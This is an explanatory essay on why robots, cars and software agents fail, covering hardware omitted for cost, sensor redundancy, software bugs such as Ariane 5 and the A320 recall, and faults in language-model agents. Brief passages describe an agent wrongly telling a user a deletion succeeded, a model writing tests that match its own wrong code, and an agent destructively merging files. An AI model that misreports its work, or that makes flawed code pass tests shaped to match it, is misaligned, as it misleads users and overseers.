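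OpenAI does not expect replaying past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but a service handling a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily. OpenAI therefore still relies on people and programs that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Past conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask once a model gains an ability, such as using a new tool.

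## Common cases left unhandled because the hardware costs too much

Some failures happen every day, and the makers knew they would. The maker of an armless hotel robot, for instance, knows it can't press lift buttons but has decided that an arm isn't worth its cost.

An arm has drawbacks beyond its purchase price. It adds weight and draws power, so the robot needs a bigger battery. Its software takes processor time that the robot also needs for avoiding people. It breaks down, so the owner has to pay for repairs and either keep a spare or do without the robot for a while.

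Limited power can rule out an ability altogether. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) warns that a fully autonomous rover on a crewed mission might need a computer that uses too much power, and that much of its computing would be for situations the rover is unlikely to meet. The paper gives no figures, but suppose a rover collects 900 watt-hours a day. A 25-watt computer running non-stop would use 600 of them, leaving a third for driving, heating and instruments.

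Dorais and colleagues favored a rover that drives itself across dull, safe ground and calls a person when the ground becomes interesting or treacherous. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, so for long missions the person would have to be an astronaut on Mars. Astronauts' time is also limited. In a 90-day test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, a crew of four spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repairs alone, even with constant support from the ground.

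### The CoBots

Help is much easier to get in an office building, where people are already walking past. Carnegie Mellon's CoBots, the armless robots mentioned earlier, relied on passers-by for years. Manuela Veloso, who led the project, explained in MIT Technology Review's *Next Generation Robot Needs Your Help* that it is very hard to program a robot to grab any object, even if it has arms. Her main obstacle was therefore the engineering, and the price of the arm may have mattered little.

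*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early CoBot that escorted visitors to meetings. The robot estimated its chance of success before each action and asked for help if the chance was below a threshold. For opening a door or picking up a cup of coffee the chance was zero, so it always asked. Driving was less clear-cut. CoBot worked out its position from wifi signal strength and kept a large set of guesses about where it was. It could be uncertain because the guesses were spread too widely, or because some implied that it should turn and others that it should go straight.

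The researchers sent the robot round a schedule of twelve meetings, 818 metres in all, using different rules for when to ask for help. Without any help, it took 1,692 seconds. When it asked only if both kinds of uncertainty were present, it asked eight questions and finished in 1,653 seconds. When either kind was enough, it asked 62 questions, spent more than eight minutes waiting for answers and took 2,015 seconds. Five real visitors then tried the robot on a shorter schedule. Four of them thought it asked for help too often, but four said they would use it again.

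The experiment took place on one floor and the questions were about location, so it did not test whether people would help with lifts. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) report a better test in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*. They ran CoBot-2 on four floors for two hours every weekday for two weeks, and anyone in the building could book it over the web. At the lift, the robot needed somebody to press the call button, tell it which lift had come, hold the door, press the button for the floor and tell it when they had reached that floor. An arm might have let the robot press the buttons and hold the door, but the robot still could not have reliably detected which lift had come or when it had reached the right floor.

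CoBot-2 took nine hours and 13 minutes to complete 140 tasks, 66 of which involved the lift. It spent an hour and two minutes of that time waiting for help at the lift, which is 11% of the total and just under a minute per lift task. If nobody helped within five minutes, the robot emailed the research group.

The waits were short largely because the robot was a novelty. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, found that people were following it around to see what it did. Normally, somebody came to the lift only about every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another. The researchers therefore programmed CoBot to wait at the lift for about as long as it would take to fetch someone from a nearby office, then go and look for help there if nobody had come. If fetching someone takes three minutes, CoBot spends at most about six,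 twice as long as if it had gone at once. In a later trial, after the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before setting off.

By November 2014, four CoBots, which still had no arms, had travelled 1,006 kilometres in 3,199 outings, according to *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016).

A robot with arms would still have needed help. In *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, Arlt, Reister and colleagues simulated a robot in seven situations, from an empty lobby to a crowded one. It succeeded 47% of the time when it relied on its arms, 65% when it relied on people to press the buttons, and 91% when it used its arms but could ask people for help. The real robot managed to press a button only about half the time. When a person was standing at the buttons, the simulated robot got going about 15 seconds sooner if it asked them to press one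 than if it asked them to move.

### When an arm is worth buying

Suppose an arm costs $6,000 a year, including repairs and software. Without it, the robot makes 5,000 requests for help a year, each taking half a minute of somebody's time. At $30 an hour, that comes to

*5,000 × (0.5 ÷ 60) × $30 = $1,250*.

Each request costs 25 cents, so the arm would pay for itself only above 24,000 requests a year, or about 66 a day.

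The answer depends heavily on what happens when help is slow, and also on how much of the $6,000 is for software, which a larger fleet can share. In the table below, the arm costs $2,000 a year and the software costs $40,000 a year, shared at first among ten robots. Each row changes the original example only as described.

| Change to the example | Asking, per robot per year | Arm, per robot per year |
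|---|---|---|
| None | $1,250 | $6,000 |
| The robot waits 190 seconds per request, and its time is worth $5 an hour | $2,570 | $6,000 |
| Nobody is near for one request in ten, so an employee spends ten minutes coming to help | $3,625 | $6,000 |
| One request in 100 delays something urgent, which does $100 of harm | $6,250 | $6,000 |
| The fleet grows to 100 robots | $1,250 | $2,400 |
| The fleet grows to 100 robots and the arm itself falls to $500 a year | $1,250 | $900 |

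A few urgent deliveries matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. A hospital might therefore buy an arm for its robots when an office would not, even if the hospital's robots used the lift no more often than the office's.

The table assumes that the arm always works. If it fails half the time, as Arlt and colleagues' did, the robot still has to make 2,500 requests, so in the original example the arm saves only $625 a year. But each request may come to cost more than 25 cents, which would favor the arm. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people and found that they would be less willing to help a robot that had asked them recently or often. A hundred robots in one building could make people much less willing to help.

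The calculation also includes everyone's time, which the robot's owner may not count. Passers-by in a hotel each give half a minute unpaid, so the owner could reasonably treat their help as almost free. The CoBots imposed less on people, because most of those they asked at the lift were about to press the button anyway.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

The best-known argument over leaving out hardware is about driverless cars. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla removed radar from its mass-market cars in 2021, and its driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now relies on cameras. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

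Cost was once a prominent part of Tesla's case against additional sensors. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". Since then he has mainly argued that more kinds of sensor make a car less safe, because their readings can conflict and the software has to choose which to use. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated digest of public statements, reports that Tesla also tried its own high-precision radar on some cars and dropped it because it made the combined signal noisier. Tesla expects to make up for the missing sensors by training its software on data from millions of cars.

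Price is a much weaker reason to leave out lidar than it used to be. The roof-mounted units on early test cars cost about $75,000. According to the digest, automotive lidar in China now costs around 1,000 yuan, or roughly $140, and cars selling for about 100,000 yuan have it. Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, announced similar pricing in 2024, when it said it would sell a lidar for under $200 the following year. A carmaker still has to pay for installation, processing and repairs, and a robotaxi usually has several lidars, some of them more expensive.

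Critics of Musk's main argument say that cameras fail in predictable conditions. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American site Electrek, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later acknowledged in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no good enough radar existed, although such radars are now widely available.

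Musk is right that disagreement between sensors causes trouble. A car that brakes whenever its radar registers a bridge as an obstacle will be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. But a disagreement is also a sign that something is wrong, and a car with only cameras has no such sign when glare hides a pedestrian. How much a second kind of sensor helps depends on how well the software uses the disagreement.

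The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It now concerns nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

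In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way.

The outcome may not settle the argument about sensors. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) focuses on whether the software detects that poor visibility is degrading its performance and alerts the driver in time. A car with only cameras could do this if it detected fog early enough. Nine crashes also don't establish a rate without data on how far the cars drove in such conditions or how often similar cars with radar crashed. Waymo's record is much better documented, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lidar because Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their software, maps and where they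 drive.

### What a second or third sensor buys

Designers can also add another copy of the same sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a wrong reading on one trip in 1,000. If the two sensors' faults are independent, both are wrong on one trip in a million, and exactly one is wrong on about one trip in 500. When only one is wrong, the software can detect that the readings differ but can't determine which is correct. A pair is therefore useful mainly where the agent can safely stop or hand over control.

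With three sensors, the software can go with the majority. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong, and the chance of that is

*3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²*,

where *p* is the chance that any one sensor is wrong. For *p* = 1/1,000, this is about three in a million. That is slightly worse than the one in a million for a pair, but the robot can keep working when a single sensor goes wrong. The owner pays for this with three times the purchase price, weight and power, and with three times as many sensor repairs. The same arithmetic applies to duplicate and triplicate computers.

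These figures don't hold when faults share a cause, as with the robotaxis in a power cut. Suppose one fault in ten has a cause that affects every copy of a sensor, such as fog or a bad batch of parts. All the copies are then wrong together on one trip in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the calculation for an independent pair suggests. Adding a third copy hardly changes the rate. Sensors of different types share fewer causes of faults, which is a good argument for combining cameras with radar. Even so, three sensors on Serve's delivery robot in Chicago failed to detect clean glass at the same time.

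The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because every aircraft already carried two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS, the system that pushed the nose down in both crashes, used only one of them on any given flight. The price of another sensor can't have been Boeing's reason for this design.

In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's transport safety investigators traced the use of a single sensor to Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted push from MCAS, so it rated the hazard as mild enough for the certification rules to allow one sensor. The assumption was wrong, partly because the faulty reading also set off several other warnings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down again. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under heavy pressure over costs and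 deadlines throughout the programme. That pressure may have affected how carefully people checked the assumption, but it isn't evidence that anybody chose one sensor to save money.

Boeing fixed MCAS by making it compare the two sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Two sensors are enough for this because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### Computing the cheapest adequate hardware

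It is difficult to choose parts one at a time, because each affects what the others must do. Suppose a robot weighs 40 kilograms without its battery, and the battery has to weigh a tenth as much as the whole robot, itself included. If the designers add a ten-kilogram arm, the battery's weight, *b*, must satisfy

*b = 0.1 × (50 + b)*.

They can solve this by starting with no battery and repeatedly correcting its weight. The corrections give 5 kilograms, then 5.5, then 5.55, and settle at about 5.56. Without the arm, the battery would have weighed 4.44 kilograms, so the ten-kilogram arm adds 11.1 kilograms altogether. If the battery had to weigh as much as the whole robot, the calculated weight would grow for ever, so no such robot is possible.

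Andrea Censi, a robotics researcher, generalised this procedure in *A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design* (2015). Designers describe each part by what it provides and what it needs, such as the range of a sensor and the power it draws. If demanding more of a part never reduces what it needs, the same kind of repeated correction finds the designs that can do the task and need the least, or shows that no design can do it. The result is often a list, since one design may be lighter and another less expensive. In 2021, Gioele Zardini, Censi and colleagues used the method to choose a self-driving car's hardware and software together.

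A co-design program can only work from the task description it receives. If the designers leave out fog, it will recommend sensors that are useless in fog. It will also remove spare capacity that the described task doesn't require, such as a stronger motor or a faster processor, even though an agent may need that capacity in an unforeseen situation.

### Cheaper models for routine requests

Developers of software agents pay for computing rather than robot arms. To cut that cost, they can send simple requests to a small, cheap model or limit how long a model reasons before it answers.

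OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5, from August 2025, show roughly what developers save and lose by using a smaller model or turning off extended reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, GPT-5 solved 74.9% with extended reasoning and 52.8% without it. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, solved 71.0% with reasoning, at a fifth of GPT-5's price per token (the fragment of text developers are charged for). Newer models have overtaken these, but developers face the same choice with them.

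Suppose a task costs 50 cents with the larger model and ten cents with the smaller one. The smaller model saves 40 cents but fails on an extra 3.9 tasks in 100. Dividing the saving by the extra chance of failure gives

*$0.40 ÷ 0.039 ≈ $10*,

so the smaller model is the better choice only if a failure does less than about $10 of harm. That may well be true of a draft that somebody will read before using it. It is much less likely for an agent that can delete files.

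If the developer can detect failures, the small model can try every task first and the large one can take over the 29% that it gets wrong. The average cost per task is 10 + 0.29 × 50 = 24.5 cents, about half the price of using the large model for everything. This works for programming tasks with good automatic tests, but the developer may have no way to detect a mistake in a contract summary without paying for the large model or a lawyer.

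Many services instead use a router, a program that chooses a model by estimating how hard each request is. ChatGPT's router broke down for part of the day after GPT-5's launch, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A working router can also misjudge a request. "Tidy up this folder" sounds routine, but the folder may contain the only copy of a signed contract. A small model that detects the danger can still pass the task to a larger one before deleting anything, for another 40 or 50 cents. A hotel robot built without an arm can't get one when it reaches the lift.

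## Software bugs

An agent can have all the hardware it needs and a planned response to its situation, and still fail because of a bug in its software. Programmers catch many bugs the first time they run the program. The bugs that remain at release tend to appear only under unusual conditions.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) uses the standard engineering terms fault, error and failure for the stages by which a bug reaches users. A fault is the original defect, such as a missing line of code. An error is the abnormal behaviour the fault causes inside the program, such as a wrong value in memory. A failure is misbehaviour that users notice. Many faults stay in a program for years without causing an error, and many errors disappear before they do any harm.

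Suppose a hotel robot's program records that the lift doors are open, and clears the record when the robot drives out. If a guest cancels the order while the robot is in the lift, a different piece of code takes it back to the lobby, and the programmer forgot to clear the record there. On the next lift trip, the doors are still recorded as open, so the robot drives into them while they are closed. The robot restarts every night, which wipes its memory, so the failure only happens when a cancellation in the lift is followed by another lift trip on the same day. Testing cancellations and lift trips separately will not reveal the bug.

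Yuan and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 serious failures from five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 77% needed more than one event to set them off, and in 88% of those cases the order of events mattered. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large IBM operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of triggers, the conditions that turn hidden faults into failures, changed over that time.

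### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Customers find such faults because many of them run the same program. If 5,000 customers run it all year, each such fault will cause about one error.

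A third of a program's faults need not cause a third of its failures. Suppose a program has 99 faults, of which 33 each appear once in 5,000 years and 66 each appear once in 50 years. The 33 rare faults then cause only 0.5% of failures. Ladkin (2005) therefore goes too far in *Taking Software Seriously* by inferring from Adams's data that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs comes from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which customers find early. He also warned that repairs introduce new mistakes, so after long use a customer may do better to leave a rare fault alone until it causes trouble.

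That advice suits an office computer better than an aircraft, where the first appearance of a fault may kill people. Finding rare faults in advance gets steadily harder, for the same reason as finding rare road hazards. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command and control system, the average running time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

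### Code for emergencies

Bugs last longest in code that rarely runs. Suppose a robot has one routine for calling a lift and another for handling a lift in fire service, and each has a bug that causes a failure in one run out of ten. If the robot takes the lift 20 times a day, it will probably hit the first bug on its first day. If it meets a lift in fire service once every ten years, the second bug will take about a century to appear. In a fleet of 1,000 such robots, though, the second bug will cause a failure about every five weeks.

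The rule for deciding which cases to handle therefore needs another term. If *q* is the chance that the response works when the robot needs it, the response is worth building only if

*f × q × H > C*,

where *f* is again the frequency of the case, *H* the harm a good response prevents and *C* its cost. Because the response gets so little use, designers are likely to overestimate *q*.

Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal problem and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures. The developers had foreseen almost all of these problems but had written careless responses. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the program ignored the problem or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole system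 in response to far too broad a class of problems. One response, which consisted of a log entry and the comment "TODO", brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. The bugs behind a further 23% of the catastrophic failures would have been found if anyone had run the faulty lines even once.

The sample contains only reported failures and leaves out all the times when such code worked, so the 92% is not the chance that an emergency response will fail. But the shutdowns do show that a response can be more dangerous than the problem it is meant to handle. The same is true when a car brakes hard on a motorway because one sensor has briefly stopped working.

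Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each emergency response and working backwards to a test that triggers it. They also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the crudest mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools.

### Ariane 5

Code can also fail when its surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An official inquiry traced the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number had never grown that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed about five times as fast.

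When the conversion failed, the navigation computer shut itself down, as its specification required. A backup was supposed to take over if the computer broke, but it ran the same program and had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had known that seven conversions could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save processor time, because they expected those three values to stay well within the limit. This was a sensible decision for Ariane 4, and the conversion worked as intended there, so calling it a bug is a little misleading. The mistake was to reuse it on Ariane 5 without checking the assumptions behind it. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Nobody ran the navigation system through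 a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which would have exposed the problem.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down without any command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a summary by French investigators, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the wings and tail. Four weeks later, regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify certain ELACs before the next flight.

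In a statement carried by AirInsight, Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, which it said might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and said that ELAC B hardware running software version L104 was vulnerable. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's original order in July, is more cautious. It describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor" and names neither software nor radiation as the cause. It requires airlines to change ELAC B units from standard L104 to L103+, or to a later approved unit. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineer on a safety mailing list pointed out that the original order also said "replace" or "modify", not "install L103+ software".

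Even so, the fix suggests that software played a part. The aviation newsletter Visual Approach says the fix includes returning to an earlier version of the software. The NTSB's preliminary report, reposted by Adam Report (2026), says that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC's software as a possible contributing factor. Visual Approach also disputes that there was a solar flare, but the absence of a flare would not rule out radiation. SCSC (2026), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explains that a single cosmic ray or neutron can flip a bit in a chip, and that software can protect against this by detecting and correcting the change.

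Most likely, therefore, a particle corrupted a value, the hardware did not prevent this, and the newer software, L104, handled the corrupted value worse than the old software had. If L104's specification required it to withstand such a change, it had a bug and malfunctioned; otherwise, it had what ISO calls an insufficiency.

Software is much easier to replace than hardware. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft covered by the warning needed only a quick update from the cockpit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft but gives no figure for parts.

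### What testing can establish

Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why no practical test can show that software is this reliable. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. A tester would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing without a failure would also take too long, because by the rule of three it would need to cover three billion hours to support a limit of one failure per billion hours.

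Testers usually repair bugs as they find them, and can extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell with each repair. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

These numbers assume that the program processes ten inputs a second, like a flight-control system. A program that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail, so its expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. This helps with emergency routines, because a simulator can call them much more often than real emergencies would. However, the result depends on how well the simulated emergencies match real ones.

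Another option is to have several teams write the same program separately and then take a vote among the versions' outputs, as with triplicate sensors. If three versions run once a second and each fails independently on one run in a million, the vote will fail about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the chance of the vote failing in any hour could be as high as about one in 100.

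*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

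Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But 1,255 of the cases made more than one version fail, and two cases made eight versions fail. Given the versions' individual failure rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson's figures also show roughly how much voting would have helped. The average version failed on 702 cases in a million. Among three versions picked at random, at least two fail together on about 37 cases in a million, which is 19 times better than one version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

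Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, not just when it is 180 degrees. Parts of a problem that are hard for one programmer are often hard for others too.

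Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not claim that the result would hold for all software. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can establish that very reliable versions fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Cost was long the main practical objection to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the idea again now that language models write programs cheaply. Versions from one model could easily share more mistakes than versions by 27 students, so the experimenters need to measure shared failures, as Knight and Leveson did.

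### Bugs in driverless cars

The largest public collections of driverless-car bugs come from open-source projects. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Joshua Garcia and colleagues examined 499 bugs that developers had fixed in two self-driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Incorrect algorithms and incorrect configurations each caused a little over a quarter of them. Planning, the component that decides where the car should go, had the most bugs.

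These numbers don't measure how dangerous the bugs are. A bad configuration file may only stop the software from starting, while a small error in the planning code could steer a car into a cyclist. Not all the "incorrect algorithms" clearly depart from what somebody intended, either. If a planner leaves too little room when it passes a parked lorry, a developer may increase the distance and record the change as a bug fix, even if no document stated how much room to leave.

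In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. Some had slowed down or stopped first, then driven on. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations.

The correct behavior was specified in this case, because state law tells drivers when to stop for a school bus and when they may move again, and Waymo certainly meant its cars to obey. Even so, not every violation was necessarily a bug in the narrow sense. Waymo said that in one Atlanta incident, its car had approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. That would be a problem of sensing, or of a rule that failed to allow for hidden lights. In other cases, the code may have departed from its design, or a trained model may have learned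 the rule imperfectly. The recall does not establish which of these happened, and American law doesn't require it to, because a safety defect can be grounds for a recall whether or not the software did what its designers intended.

### Bugs in language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a trained model and ordinary software that sends the model its instructions, reads its replies, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects and sorted them by the part of the system where they occurred. Their counts for the four main groups add up to 370.

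| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A database tool hid the errors that occurred during a deletion |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent did not stop, because its rule for ending a task was wrong |
| Context and memory | 67 | A program crashed when it received nothing where it expected a pair of values |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | A coding agent's tool calls failed because their arguments had the wrong structure |

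Most of these are familiar kinds of bug. Even those in the "reasoning" group are mostly in the software around the model, such as wrong settings or miscounted tokens. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the form of data one component produced and the form another expected. The second most common, at 22%, was changes in outside software that the project relied on. An agent can therefore stop working because another company has updated its product, even if nobody has changed the agent's own code.

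Error handling appears here too, with 47 faults. These faults are particularly risky in an agent because the model plans its next step from what its tools report. If a tool doesn't report that a deletion failed, the model may tell the user that the file is gone.

The catalogue probably understates bad decisions by the model, because Shah and colleagues built it from closed issues and accepted code changes, and a developer can't correct a model's poor judgment by changing a line of Python. In their survey of 145 practitioners, 84% said the catalogue covered the faults they had met, but some suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

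Agents also write new code while they work, so some bugs don't exist until the agent meets the situation, and developers can't find them before release. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) analysed 104 failures in 204 runs of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. One agent had to count the functions described on a web page. It wrote a program that treated every list of a certain type as a description of functions, but the page also used such lists for other things, so the count was wrong.

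### When a trained model makes a mistake

Some of a trained model's mistakes are clearly bugs, such as returning a poem where it must return a date, or repeating an error from mislabelled training examples. In unusual cases, though, there is often no intended response to compare the model's with. For example, an office agent might tidy a shared folder by merging two reports with nearly the same name, destroying a version that a colleague needed. If the training examples were sound and no guideline mentioned similar file names, there is no fault to identify as the original cause.

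Missing code and faults in a model's learned behaviour need different repairs. A programmer who finds a missing line can add it, then rerun the old tests to check that little else has changed. A developer who retrains a model to be careful with similar file names changes the same numbers that determine all its other behaviour, so the model may become too cautious and ask permission even to rename a holiday photo. Developers can also add a firm rule outside the model, such as keeping a copy of every file the agent alters. They can test this rule directly, and a failure to keep the copy is definitely a bug.

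### Fuzzing and formal proof

Fuzzing automatically looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of random or distorted inputs. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further, which helps them reach routines that ordinary use seldom runs. By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped find more than 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects.

A fuzzer needs a way to recognise failures. Crashes and forbidden uses of memory are easy to detect, but a plausible wrong answer is not. Knight and Leveson could compare answers with a reference program, but robot designers rarely have one. They can fuzz a driving simulator and look for collisions, but a car that waits forever behind a parked van will pass the test unless someone also defines waiting too long as a failure.

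Formal proof can rule out whole classes of bugs for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof covering about 8,700 lines of its code. They wrote a precise mathematical description of everything the kernel may do, then proved that the code never does anything else, with a computer checking each step. Testing had found 16 defects before they began the proof, and the work on it uncovered another 144.

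The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the code correctly, and that some low-level and start-up code was right. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The assumption about hardware still fails when a particle flips a bit in memory. The proof also doesn't cover whether programs running on the kernel behave sensibly, so a fault in one of those programs could still make a robot drive down the stairs.

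The Ariane 5 failure shows how much a proof about software depends on its assumptions. To prove that the conversion never overflowed, engineers would have had to assume some range of horizontal speeds. With Ariane 4's range, they could have produced a valid proof, and the rocket would still have broken up. But the proof would have stated the assumption explicitly, and somebody might have checked it before reusing the code.

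### Bugs that AI finds and bugs that it writes

AI systems have become very good at finding old bugs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the bug.

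The FFmpeg bug resembles the one that destroyed Ariane 5. FFmpeg numbers each section of a video frame and uses 65,535 in a table to mean "no section here". Ordinary frames have only a few sections, but in a frame with 65,536, one section gets the reserved number, and the program then writes to memory it should not touch. Running the line exposed the fault only when the value was extraordinary. The model could infer that value from the code.

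Developers still have to repair the bugs that are found. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, and attackers can use similar models to look for them. The method also works best on behavior that everybody agrees is wrong, such as a program writing outside its memory. It helps less with a robot that has no clear specification.

AI also adds bugs. CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 470 open-source code changes in December 2025. It found an average of 10.8 problems in changes written partly by AI and 6.5 in those written by people alone. The company has an interest in the result, and the AI-assisted changes may have been for different kinds of work. Researchers at Georgia Tech traced six newly published vulnerabilities to AI-written code in January 2026 and 35 in March, though some of the increase may be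 because AI now writes more code.

Developers often ask the same model to write a program and its tests. If the model misinterprets a lift's fire-service signal, it may write a routine that responds wrongly and a test that expects the same wrong response. The program will then pass the test. A second model may catch the mistake, but it may also repeat it. Students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately at two universities and still made some of the same mistakes.

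## Missing reasoning

An agent with the right sensors, a suitable action available and bug-free software can still fail because it can't work out what to do in time. Designers can work out responses in advance and store them, or give the agent a method for finding a response when it needs one. Researchers argued over this choice in the late 1980s, and much of the argument applies to the large models that now control robots and cars.

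### Storing a response to every situation

A classical planning program starts from one situation and one goal, and produces a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. If something interferes halfway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the program only the goal and having it produce a "universal plan", which prescribes a reaction for every situation the robot might be in. The robot would look up its current situation before each step. In his example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby moves them, and the plan has an entry for every arrangement the baby might create.

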